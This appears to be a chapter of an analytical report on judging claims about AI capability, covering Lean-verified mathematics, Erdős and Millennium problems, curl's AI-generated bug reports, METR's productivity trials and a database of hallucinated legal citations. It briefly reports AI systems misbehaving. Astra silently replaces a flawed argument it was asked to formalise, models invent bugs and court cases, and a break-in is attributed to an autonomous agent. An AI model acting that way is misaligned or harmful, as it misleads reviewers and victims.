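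AlphaEvolve, its 2025 successor, used stronger models and worked on longer programs. It found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969 needs. DeepMind said it tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems, and that the system matched the best known answer on about 75% and beat it on 20%. DeepMind chose the problems, but it did report how many it tried.

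*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured how much repeated attempts alone improve a model's results. An open model was given the bug reports in SWE-bench Lite, a smaller benchmark related to SWE-bench Verified. It fixed 15.9% of the bugs in one try. With 250 tries per bug, at least one attempt succeeded on 56% of them, compared with 43% for the best single-try score of any system at the time.

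If the model had a 15.9% chance of fixing each bug on every try, 250 tries would have fixed practically all of them. Instead, it failed all 250 times on 44% of the bugs, which puts its success rate on each of those below about 1.2%. Repeated tries therefore help only with problems that a model can already solve occasionally.

Reaching 56% also required using the benchmark's hidden tests, which a programmer at work doesn't have, to recognise a good fix. Brown and colleagues found that without an automatic checker, the usual ways of choosing among answers, such as a majority vote, stopped improving after a few hundred samples.

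### What Lean checks

Mathematics now has a checker strict enough to identify correct proofs even when very few attempts succeed. Lean is a programming language in which people or models can write a proof in full detail. A small part of it, called the kernel, checks that each step follows from the axioms of logic. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that Lean has had bugs, but that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages. A bug in one version is unlikely to be in the others.

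A file that Lean accepts may still contain gaps, because Lean lets an author write "sorry" in place of a proof they intend to supply later. *Using Aristotle API for AI-Assisted Theorem Proving in Lean 4* (2026) examines an AI-written attempt at the hardest problem of the 2009 International Mathematical Olympiad, on which 540 contestants scored zero. Lean had fully verified some parts of the attempt and accepted others only because of these placeholders. A reader can easily search a file for them and list any extra axioms the author has assumed.

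Lean also checks a proof only against the formal statement as written. Suppose someone formalizes Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but mistypes it so that it covers only even numbers both above and below 2. No such numbers exist, so the statement is trivially true and Lean will accept a one-line proof. A person has to check that the formal statement matches the original problem. Lean doesn't check whether the result is new, whether it matters or whose idea it was.

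*Optimal bounds for an Erdős problem on matching integers to distinct multiples* (2026) shows how Lean handles a model's mistake. ChatGPT drafted the proof, and Aristotle, a proof-writing system from the company Harmonic, turned it into Lean. The mathematicians later noticed a gap in ChatGPT's argument, which was confusing because Lean had accepted the proof. They translated the Lean version back into ordinary language and found that Aristotle had repaired the gap with a different construction, which they adopted in the paper.

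### Erdős problems in 2026

After OpenAI's mistaken announcement about Erdős problems in October 2025, mathematicians had reason to check the next claims carefully. On 4 January 2026, Kevin Barreto announced a Lean proof for problem 728. Aristotle had written the proof from an informal argument by GPT-5.2 Pro. After another round with both systems, he had a formal proof of the full problem on 6 January. According to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026), problem 728 was the first Erdős problem that people recognised as solved autonomously by AI. A contributor, who had often found older solutions to problems supposedly solved by AI, searched the literature for one to this problem and found none.

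Other early results were less impressive than they first seemed. Problem 397 turned out to be a question from China's 2012 selection test for the Olympiad. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes the January solutions as generally regarded as low-hanging fruit, including the one to problem 728, which was open but minor and could be solved with known methods. The proofs were all correct, but checking them in Lean could not reveal that one of the problems was an old exam question.

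Correct proofs can take a long time to confirm in Lean. *LeanMarathon* (2026) formalised results from two papers on four Erdős problems, including one that a Google DeepMind agent had solved on its own in December 2025. Aristotle had failed on both papers after tens of hours. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a more extreme case. An OpenAI model settled Erdős's unit distance conjecture in 18 pages, but the Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines. The 18-page proof could cite a deep theorem that nobody had yet written in Lean, while the formal proof had to derive it from scratch.

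On Epoch's benchmark of 68 harder Erdős problems, Astra solved two within the $300 limit. Epoch could check both proofs without trusting Astra, because a program called Comparator accepted a proof only if it established exactly the statement Epoch had supplied, with no extra axioms. Adamczewski and Bloom report that 50 of the formal statements came from a public library and that Bloom read the other 18, which Epoch's own software had produced.

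Epoch AI then tried again with larger budgets and different set-ups, and Astra solved three more. It disproved problem 74 in all six attempts and proved problem 126 in all four, but it solved none of the other 63 problems in 172 attempts. Much as in the bug reports, the model solves a few problems fairly dependably and many not at all. The 172 failures put its average success rate on the unsolved problems below about 2%, but most of them got only a few attempts, so it could still solve some with more.

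By 29 October, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, many of them in a single release from OpenAI. So the 3% score in September fairly measured one model on a small budget, but it was a poor guide to what a laboratory could do weeks later with a newer model.

Mathematicians outside the companies have started to use the proofs. The Erdős–Sós conjecture says, roughly, that a network with enough connections must contain every branching pattern of a given size. A team was proofreading a paper on a more general conjecture of their own when they learned that Astra had proved Erdős–Sós. In *Are trees really just butterflies in disguise?* (2026), they adapted Astra's counting argument by hand to prove their conjecture. Their adaptation is better evidence that Astra's proof contained an idea people could understand than a Lean certificate is.

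### The price of a solution

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that Astra had solved or advanced ten long-standing problems, and published Lean proofs with no placeholders for missing steps. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Says Unreleased Astra Model Advanced 10 Long-Standing Math Problems* gives an estimated cost of $2,000 for generating all ten solutions.

Epoch's two solutions cost $218 and $247, close to that figure. But Epoch also paid for the 66 attempts that failed. The whole run cost roughly $20,000, or $10,000 per solved problem. All of Epoch's attempts together cost more than $220,000 and produced five solutions, at about $44,000 each. The comparison is rough because the problems differed from OpenAI's, but a cost that leaves out the failures can be too low by a factor of fifty or more. eWeek's *OpenAI's New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* notes that OpenAI's Noam Brown admitted to unsuccessful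 attempts at other major problems, but that the company hadn't said how many there were, what they cost or how much human guidance the model received.

### Navier–Stokes

On 8 September, OpenAI announced a much larger result in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), a proof that a fluid at rest, pushed by a smooth force, can develop a singularity in finite time. A singularity is a point where the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, break down. Mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether this can happen to a smooth flow. The question is one of seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute.

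The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports that the result came from as many as 10,000 copies of an unreleased model working for about 88 hours, at a cost of millions of dollars in computing. OpenAI had tried the model on all six Millennium problems then open, so the announcement also disclosed failures.

In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared a long paper from OpenAI with the Lean proof published alongside it and found that the two differ, although readers had assumed that the proof confirmed the paper. In one lemma, the paper controls a function using four more derivatives than appear in the result, while the Lean version needs five and so proves something weaker. Another estimate differs in both content and method of proof.

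They reproduced the effect on a small scale with the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1, which is true because the expression equals (x − 1)²(x + 1). They gave Astra a proof of this with the wrong factorisation and asked it to write that argument in Lean. Astra instead returned a correct proof with the right factorisation. A reader who saw only that Lean had accepted the result would have believed the original argument was sound.

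Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that OpenAI's paper is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code proves its theorem. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the code reflects a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. So the answer to the problem is better supported than the published explanation, which human referees still need to check.

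A Lean check can't settle the dispute over credit. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had worked on closely related problems for nearly a year, partly with OpenAI's coding tool. OpenAI says that neither its staff nor its agents saw Buckmaster and Alpöge's work before it was public, but it can't rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products helped to improve its models. The proof is valid either way, but it remains uncertain how much the model achieved without drawing on their work.

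### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Only about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI called the collection raw research data and warned that results without a formal proof could contain errors.

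A day later, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts. One had a sign error that invalidated its argument, and the other two used the same construction. It also corrected 14 others. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI said an internal audit found the problems, whereas Infobae credits outside experts.

Hardly anyone had read the 722 papers by the time three were withdrawn, so 0.4% isn't a reliable error rate. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or repairable and some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, a leading advocate of Lean, looked through thirty manuscripts in his field. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that he found seven of them relevant and only one formally verified.

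The model had worked on roughly 4,000 problems, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The ratio of 372 to 4,000, about 9%, isn't a success rate, because OpenAI published only the results it judged significant, some families contain only partial answers, and more than half of the main results had no formal proof. Sutherland wants OpenAI to list the problems the model failed to solve, so that mathematicians can see which problems are hard for it.

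OpenAI also said that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that Sutherland told Scientific American people should treat this claim as unverified until they can use the model themselves. He is right to separate the claim from the theorems, because a Lean proof looks the same whether the model wrote it after one sentence of instructions or a week of hints from an expert.

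### The Riemann hypothesis

A stronger test of the self-interest argument came on 20 November, when Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. The hypothesis concerns a function whose zeros determine how far the prime numbers stray from their average spacing. Alpöge works for Anthropic, which was about to sell shares to the public, so he had a strong interest in the claim being believed. He also admitted that he didn't yet fully understand the parts Claude had worked out.

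Levent Alpöge released about 17 million lines of Lean, far more than anyone could read. Within a day, the organisation that develops Lean and the group behind its mathematical library had certified both the statement and the proof. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how they ran several independent checkers on an inert copy of the proof, in case the original files contained malicious code.

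The statement was less of a worry than in most such cases because the library already defined the Riemann hypothesis, and Alpöge's theorem matched that definition exactly. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) adds that dozens of people rebuilt the proof without errors, and that Sutherland separately confirmed that its main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* says that nobody outside the team had reported confirming the statement, but the two Lean groups' certificate explicitly covers it.

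On 22 November the Clay Institute still listed the problem as unsolved. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, so the listing isn't evidence of a flaw in the proof. By then the proof had passed about as many mechanical checks as anyone could devise. Claude's share of the credit is less certain because it rests on Alpöge's account that he chose the approach and Claude supplied key later steps.

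The certificate is also relevant to one of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts, which claims that the same function has no zeros in a region where the Riemann hypothesis rules them out. If Alpöge's proof is right, the manuscript's conclusion is true even if its own argument has a gap.

Two other recent claims had less support. On the day of the Riemann announcement, Buckmaster and Alpöge posted a paper on a version of the Navier–Stokes problem with no outside force on the fluid. The paper depends on a numerical certificate that they hadn't released, and Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reported that nobody outside the team had checked it.

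OpenAI announced in October that a model had settled half of another Millennium problem by showing that the Yang–Mills theory of particle physics has a sound mathematical basis. It chose five physicists to assess the result. They confirmed that the formal statement matched that half of the problem, and they released about a million lines of Lean but not the 1,147-page written proof. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* quotes them as saying "we do not claim to fully understand" the written version. Others can repeat the check now that the Lean code is public, but before that, readers had to rely on the physicists' word. UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results* reports that a separate panel of mathematicians had warned against giving chosen experts early access, partly because a company can use their reputations to support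 its claims.

### Bug reports and the cost of checking

Software has weaker verifiers than mathematics. A test suite runs a program on only some inputs and compares the results with the right answers, so a program can pass every test and still fail on an input the tests didn't cover. Bug reports are even harder to check, because an expert often has to read the code to find out whether the bug is real.

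The volunteers who maintain curl, a tool that transfers data over the internet and runs on billions of devices, used to pay rewards for reports of security holes. Language models made it easy to write a report that looked professional. One report in 2025 described a flaw in a function that didn't exist. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, said that more than 15% of reports had once turned out to be real, but fewer than 5% did in 2025. He ended the rewards in January 2026.

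By his account, each report took three or four people half an hour or more. At 1.75 hours of work per report, the team spent about 12 hours for each real hole when 15% of reports were genuine, and 35 hours when 5% were. The sender spent a few minutes, so the people who checked the reports did almost all the extra work caused by the model's errors.

Yet in September 2025 the security researcher Joshua Rogers sent Stenberg a long list of possible bugs found with AI tools, which led to about 50 fixes. Few of the bugs were serious security holes, but Stenberg was impressed. Rogers knew the subject and had sorted through the findings before sending them. His list therefore understates how often AI tools invent bugs, just as the other reports in curl's inbox understate their ability to find real ones.

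A demonstration can shift the work of showing that a bug is real back to the sender. If a report includes a short program that makes curl crash, a maintainer can run it in seconds, much as a mathematician can run Lean to check a proof.

### Moving Bun to Rust

Bun is an open-source program that runs JavaScript code. Anthropic bought it in December 2025, so the account of how AI moved Bun from the programming language Zig to Rust in July 2026 comes from a company that sells the AI. Because the code is public, a sceptic can examine it without relying on that account.

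A working program moved to a new language is relatively easy to verify, because outsiders can give the old and new versions the same input and look for differences. They can also run the old tests on the new program, and compare the two sets of tests in case someone deleted or weakened the ones that failed. If the new language is Rust, the compiler rules out many memory errors except in passages marked "unsafe", so counting those passages gives an idea of how much protection the move gained. Over some months, the public list of bugs will show how reliably the new version works for real users.

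None of this shows how many earlier attempts failed, what the computing cost, or how many hours Bun's engineers spent planning, correcting and rescuing the work. If the new version works, outsiders can establish that AI and a group of skilled engineers produced it together, but they would need the working records to learn how much the engineers contributed.

### Work without a cheap checker

A legal brief is only partly checkable. Software can confirm that a cited decision exists and contains the quoted text, which catches the worst hallucinations. But no program can determine whether the decision supports the argument, or whether a different argument would have persuaded the judge. The ruling is only partial evidence on the second question, since the court won't hear the case again with another brief.

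Doctors can sometimes confirm a model's diagnosis with a biopsy, but testing a treatment it suggests takes a clinical trial, which may last years and can harm people if the treatment is bad. A city can't try out 100 housing plans from a model on the same streets and keep the best.

The strategy of many tries fails in such work. If 2% of a model's drafts are good and an expert needs an hour to judge each one, she spends 50 hours on average to find a good draft, and she could probably write one sooner. If she also wrongly approves 5% of the bad drafts, most of the drafts she approves will be bad, as in the top row of the table. The model has to be right most of the time to be much help with this kind of work.

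## Trials and records of use at work

How much a model helps also depends on how fast its user would have done the work without it and how long she needs to check its output. Researchers can measure the combined effect with a randomised trial, in which they randomly choose who may use AI or which tasks it may be used for. The two groups then differ at the start only by chance, so if their results differ by more than chance would explain, access to AI caused the difference.

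A trial like this tests the fourth claim about the legal brief, that a firm benefits from using the tool. It is a poor test of whether the model can write a brief. A model might write an excellent draft, but if the lawyer spent so long checking the cases it cites that she would have been quicker alone, the trial would record a loss. Another model might save her an hour by finding one precedent, even if it couldn't write a brief.

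### Slower with AI, but sure they were faster

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known trial of this kind, which METR ran in early 2025. METR recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. The programmers listed 246 real tasks of about two hours each, and for nearly all of them a simulated coin flip decided whether AI was allowed. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

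The programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. They had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still estimated that it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts' predictions were even less accurate, with economists expecting a 39% saving and machine-learning researchers 38%.

The programmers' forecasts of how long each task would take correlated fairly well with the actual times, both with AI (0.64) and without it (0.59), so they weren't bad at judging time in general. But a programmer does each task only once, so she never sees how long it would have taken the other way. Suppose a task would take 100 minutes by hand and takes 119 with AI. If she believes AI saved her 20%, she must think the task would have taken about 149 minutes by hand. Some programmers also said working with AI took less effort, and easier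 work may seem quicker.

These users were not selling AI, yet they were wrong about whether it had helped or hurt. Users' honest impressions can therefore mislead as badly as a company's claims, and a vendor can quote satisfied customers accurately and still give a false picture. METR (2026) calls surveys "flawed but useful" evidence on AI, mainly because people find it hard to answer complicated questions about quantities.

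The slowdown doesn't show that the models couldn't do the work. Becker and colleagues had preliminary evidence that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, working alone, could often write the core of a solution to tasks from several of the same projects, though it typically left out documentation or important tests, or broke the project's style rules. So a model could do much of a task on these projects and still not be worth using for someone who had to bring its work up to the project's standard.

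An earlier trial found the opposite effect. Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, tested 96 Google engineers on an assigned task, and those with AI were about 21% faster, though the confidence interval was wide. Unlike the programmers in Becker and colleagues' trial, the Google engineers weren't choosing work from projects they had known for years. Becker and colleagues found some evidence that familiarity matters, since their programmers slowed down more on the tasks they knew best.

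### How checking uses up the time saved

A simple model shows why familiarity might matter. Suppose a task takes *T* minutes by hand. With AI, a programmer spends *c* minutes writing instructions, waiting and checking the result. She can use the result with probability *q*, and otherwise she does the task by hand. Her average time with AI is

*c* + (1 − *q*)*T*,

which is less than *T* only if *c* is less than *qT*.

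The programmers in METR's trial accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. A suggestion is usually smaller than a whole task, but 0.44 can serve as an illustrative value of *q*. On a task that takes an hour by hand, a programmer then breaks even if instructing the AI and checking its work take about 26 minutes. If they take 15 minutes, the task takes her about 49 minutes on average and she saves 11. If they take 30, it takes her about 64 minutes on average and she loses four.

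Someone who knows the code well might need only half an hour by hand. Her break-even point is 13 minutes, so the 15 minutes of instructing and checking that saved time on the longer task would now lose her about two minutes. A newcomer who would need three hours can spend an hour on checking and still save 19 minutes.

The result also depends on the model's reliability. If the programmer could use 90% of the results, the hour-long task with 15 minutes of checking would take her 21 minutes on average, instead of 49. A test suite that cut the checking time would help too. She could also skip the check, but she would then lose some of the time saved to fixing bugs later.

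### Why METR couldn't repeat its trial

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones working on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that the returning programmers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new ones took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include no effect. METR believes that AI was probably speeding up programmers by early 2026, but it calls its data "only very weak evidence" about how much.

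The main problem was that many programmers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Some refused to take part, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off more of them. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One described avoiding tasks that would take 20 hours without AI and two hours with it.

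A trial can miss a large effect if participants leave out even a few of the tasks that AI speeds up most. In an invented example, a programmer has eight two-hour tasks on which AI makes no difference and two 20-hour tasks that it cuts to two hours each. AI reduces her total from 56 hours to 20, a saving of 64%. If she submits only the eight short tasks, the trial will find no saving.

METR concludes that its figures probably understate the benefit. This conclusion relies on programmers' expectations, which were wrong in the first trial. However, it only requires programmers to have some idea of which tasks AI helps with most, which is easier to judge than how much time it saves.

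Some programmers also worked on a second task while an AI agent carried out the first, which makes time per task a poor measure. If two tasks take an hour each when done one after the other, and 90 minutes each when done at the same time, each takes 50% longer but the programmer finishes both half an hour sooner.

The 19% slowdown is a sound result for the 16 experienced programmers tested with the tools of early 2025, but it is a poor guide to how current tools affect programmers. METR's second trial suggests that AI now speeds programmers up, but doesn't give a reliable estimate of how much. METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments, and trials in which each person uses AI for all of their work or none of it.

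### Beginners in a laboratory

Most people in programming trials finish the task, and researchers compare their times, but many beginners in a laboratory never finish. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work for eight weeks with either the internet alone or the internet and leading language models. The assessors didn't know who had used AI.

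The main measure was whether a participant completed a core sequence of three procedures. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The groups differed by only one person, although a headline saying that AI didn't help would be true. The ratio of the success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

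Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. The procedures proved much harder than expected, so the trial was too small. They calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect. By the usual formula, a trial would need roughly 300 people in each group, four times as many as this one had, to have a good chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%.

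The other measures lean towards a modest benefit. On one of the separate procedures, 68.8% of the people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without it. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than one planned in advance.

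The trial therefore makes it unlikely that the models of mid-2025 tripled beginners' success at such work. It can't rule out a smaller effect, and it is weak evidence about the models of late 2026. Hong and colleagues advise against using it as an estimate of the worst case. One funder, the Frontier Model Forum, is an industry body set up by AI companies, and those companies might welcome a reassuring result. But the researchers registered their main measure in advance, and they say the funders had no authority over the design.

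A trial of computer-based tasks gave a much clearer result. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to language models raised beginners' accuracy on biology questions and coding exercises from about 5% to over 17%. A model can answer a written question, but a beginner at a bench also has to carry out the instructions by hand and notice when something has gone wrong. AI could therefore give good answers about laboratory work without making beginners competent at it.

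Over the eight weeks, participants with AI came to think it was less helpful, while those without it increasingly believed it would have helped them. People who haven't used a tool for a task may be no better at judging it than people who have.

### More code than finished software

Companies keep records for years, far longer than the weeks a trial lasts. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose technology chief set a target in June 2025 of doubling each engineer's output within a year. The chief measured output in *pull requests*, sets of code changes that a programmer submits for others to review. By April 2026 the average programmer submitted 44.3 a month, 2.09 times the 21.2 submitted before the target.

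AI may not have caused all of this, because other things changed at the company over the same months. He and colleagues compared each programmer's output before and after they started using AI with coworkers' output in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46%. Programmers weren't randomly assigned to start using AI, so the most eager may have started first. Two stricter methods put the average effect at about 14% and 18%, and neither figure is statistically significant by the usual standard. He and colleagues think those methods understate an effect that grows with use.

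The company also offered unusually favorable conditions for AI. It paid for unlimited use of the tools and encouraged everyone to experiment, so the researchers regard their estimates as closer to an upper bound than to an industry average. Even there, the gain was only about 12% in code repositories that predated 2022, compared with 44% in newer ones, and the 12% could have been due to chance. This is consistent with METR's result for programmers working on large, old projects.

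By the end, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as written by AI. AI companies publish this kind of figure about themselves, and here it accompanied a rise in output of about half. The rise in output doesn't measure value either, since a target for pull requests gives people a reason to split their work into smaller ones. He and colleagues checked for this and found that the typical pull request had grown from 35 lines to 61.

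With more code to check, the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, and the share that people reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share that drew a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share that AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share of changes that the company had to undo did not rise, which is mildly reassuring, but that measure misses faults nobody has found yet.

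Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed the work further in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, from lines of code to published software. They studied more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, a website where people store and share code, and matched each one who adopted AI tools with a similar programmer from a year earlier. A *commit* is a saved set of changes, usually smaller than a pull request, and a *release* is a version the programmer publishes for people to use.

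| Measure of output | With all three generations of AI tools, as a multiple of output without them |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Programmers wrote 17 times as much code but published only 30% more releases. Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to the work people still do between writing code and publishing it. A team that writes ten times as much code but can test and approve only 30% more will publish about 30% more. The paper's estimates suggest that extra code from AI is a very poor substitute for that human work.

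They also looked at four large app marketplaces. The number of new apps had risen moderately overall, but people's total use of new apps in the first three months after launch had not risen in any marketplace. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them. It isn't clear from the data which explanation is right. The study leaves out software that companies write for their own use.

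The two studies were not experiments, and programmers who adopt a new tool may differ from the programmers they were matched with in ways the researchers couldn't see. Still, the studies are good evidence for the criticism that AI's benefits have been smaller than the amount of AI-written code suggests. They are also evidence against the criticism that the tools can't write usable code, because people reviewed, accepted and published a good deal of that code.

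### Counting invented court cases

Courts keep a different kind of record, one of failures. In April 2025, Damien Charlotin, who teaches data analysis to law students in Paris, started a database of court decisions about AI-invented material. It had reached 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

Charlotin thinks there aren't "that many cases, all things considered". Whether 2,334 cases is many depends on how many filings people prepared with AI, which nobody has counted. Charlotin logged 376 cases for the third quarter of 2026. If people used AI for 100,000 filings in that quarter, courts caught invented material in about one in 270 of them, or about one in 27,000 if they used it for ten million.

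Even with that number, the result would be the rate at which courts catch and report inventions, which is lower than the rate at which models produce them. A case enters the database only if a model invents something, the person filing misses it, and an opponent or judge notices. Charlotin explains in *AI Hallucination Cases* that the court must also normally have found or implied in a decision that someone relied on the invention. He doesn't try to track all fake citations or all use of AI in court.

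A test can measure how often a tool hallucinates because the tester knows how many questions she asked. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues, which found that specialised legal research tools hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%, even though they look up real documents before answering. A lawyer who checks every citation could use even the worst of these tools for years without appearing in Charlotin's database.

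The count fell from 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. By 23 November Charlotin had found 117 for the fourth, a pace of about 200 for the quarter. He credits better models and tools for most of the decline. Use of AI in legal work appears to have grown over roughly the same period. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates (law students working at firms) said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. If use rose and the count fell, inventions per use probably fell too.

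The latest quarters may be incomplete, though. The database held 1,455 cases on 17 May and grew by 879 over the next six months. If the second quarter's cases were spread evenly, the quarterly figures account for only about 700 of these, which suggests that Charlotin was still finding older decisions. The kind of error may also be changing. Hicks describes mistakes that range from fake cases to arguments that subtly hurt the client, and a court is much less likely to notice such arguments than fake cases.

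The barrister Matthew Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, classifies 64% of his 100 British entries as involving people who represented themselves and 18% as involving lawyers. He warns that these figures don't show which group makes more errors, because we don't know how often either group uses AI. Some entries are only suspected uses of AI.

These court records do show that people file invented citations without noticing them, and the evidence comes from judges, who have no AI product to sell. Organisations harmed by an AI system can also provide evidence of its abilities that doesn't come from its seller. In July 2026, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed a break-in at the company, which hosts AI models, to an autonomous AI agent system.
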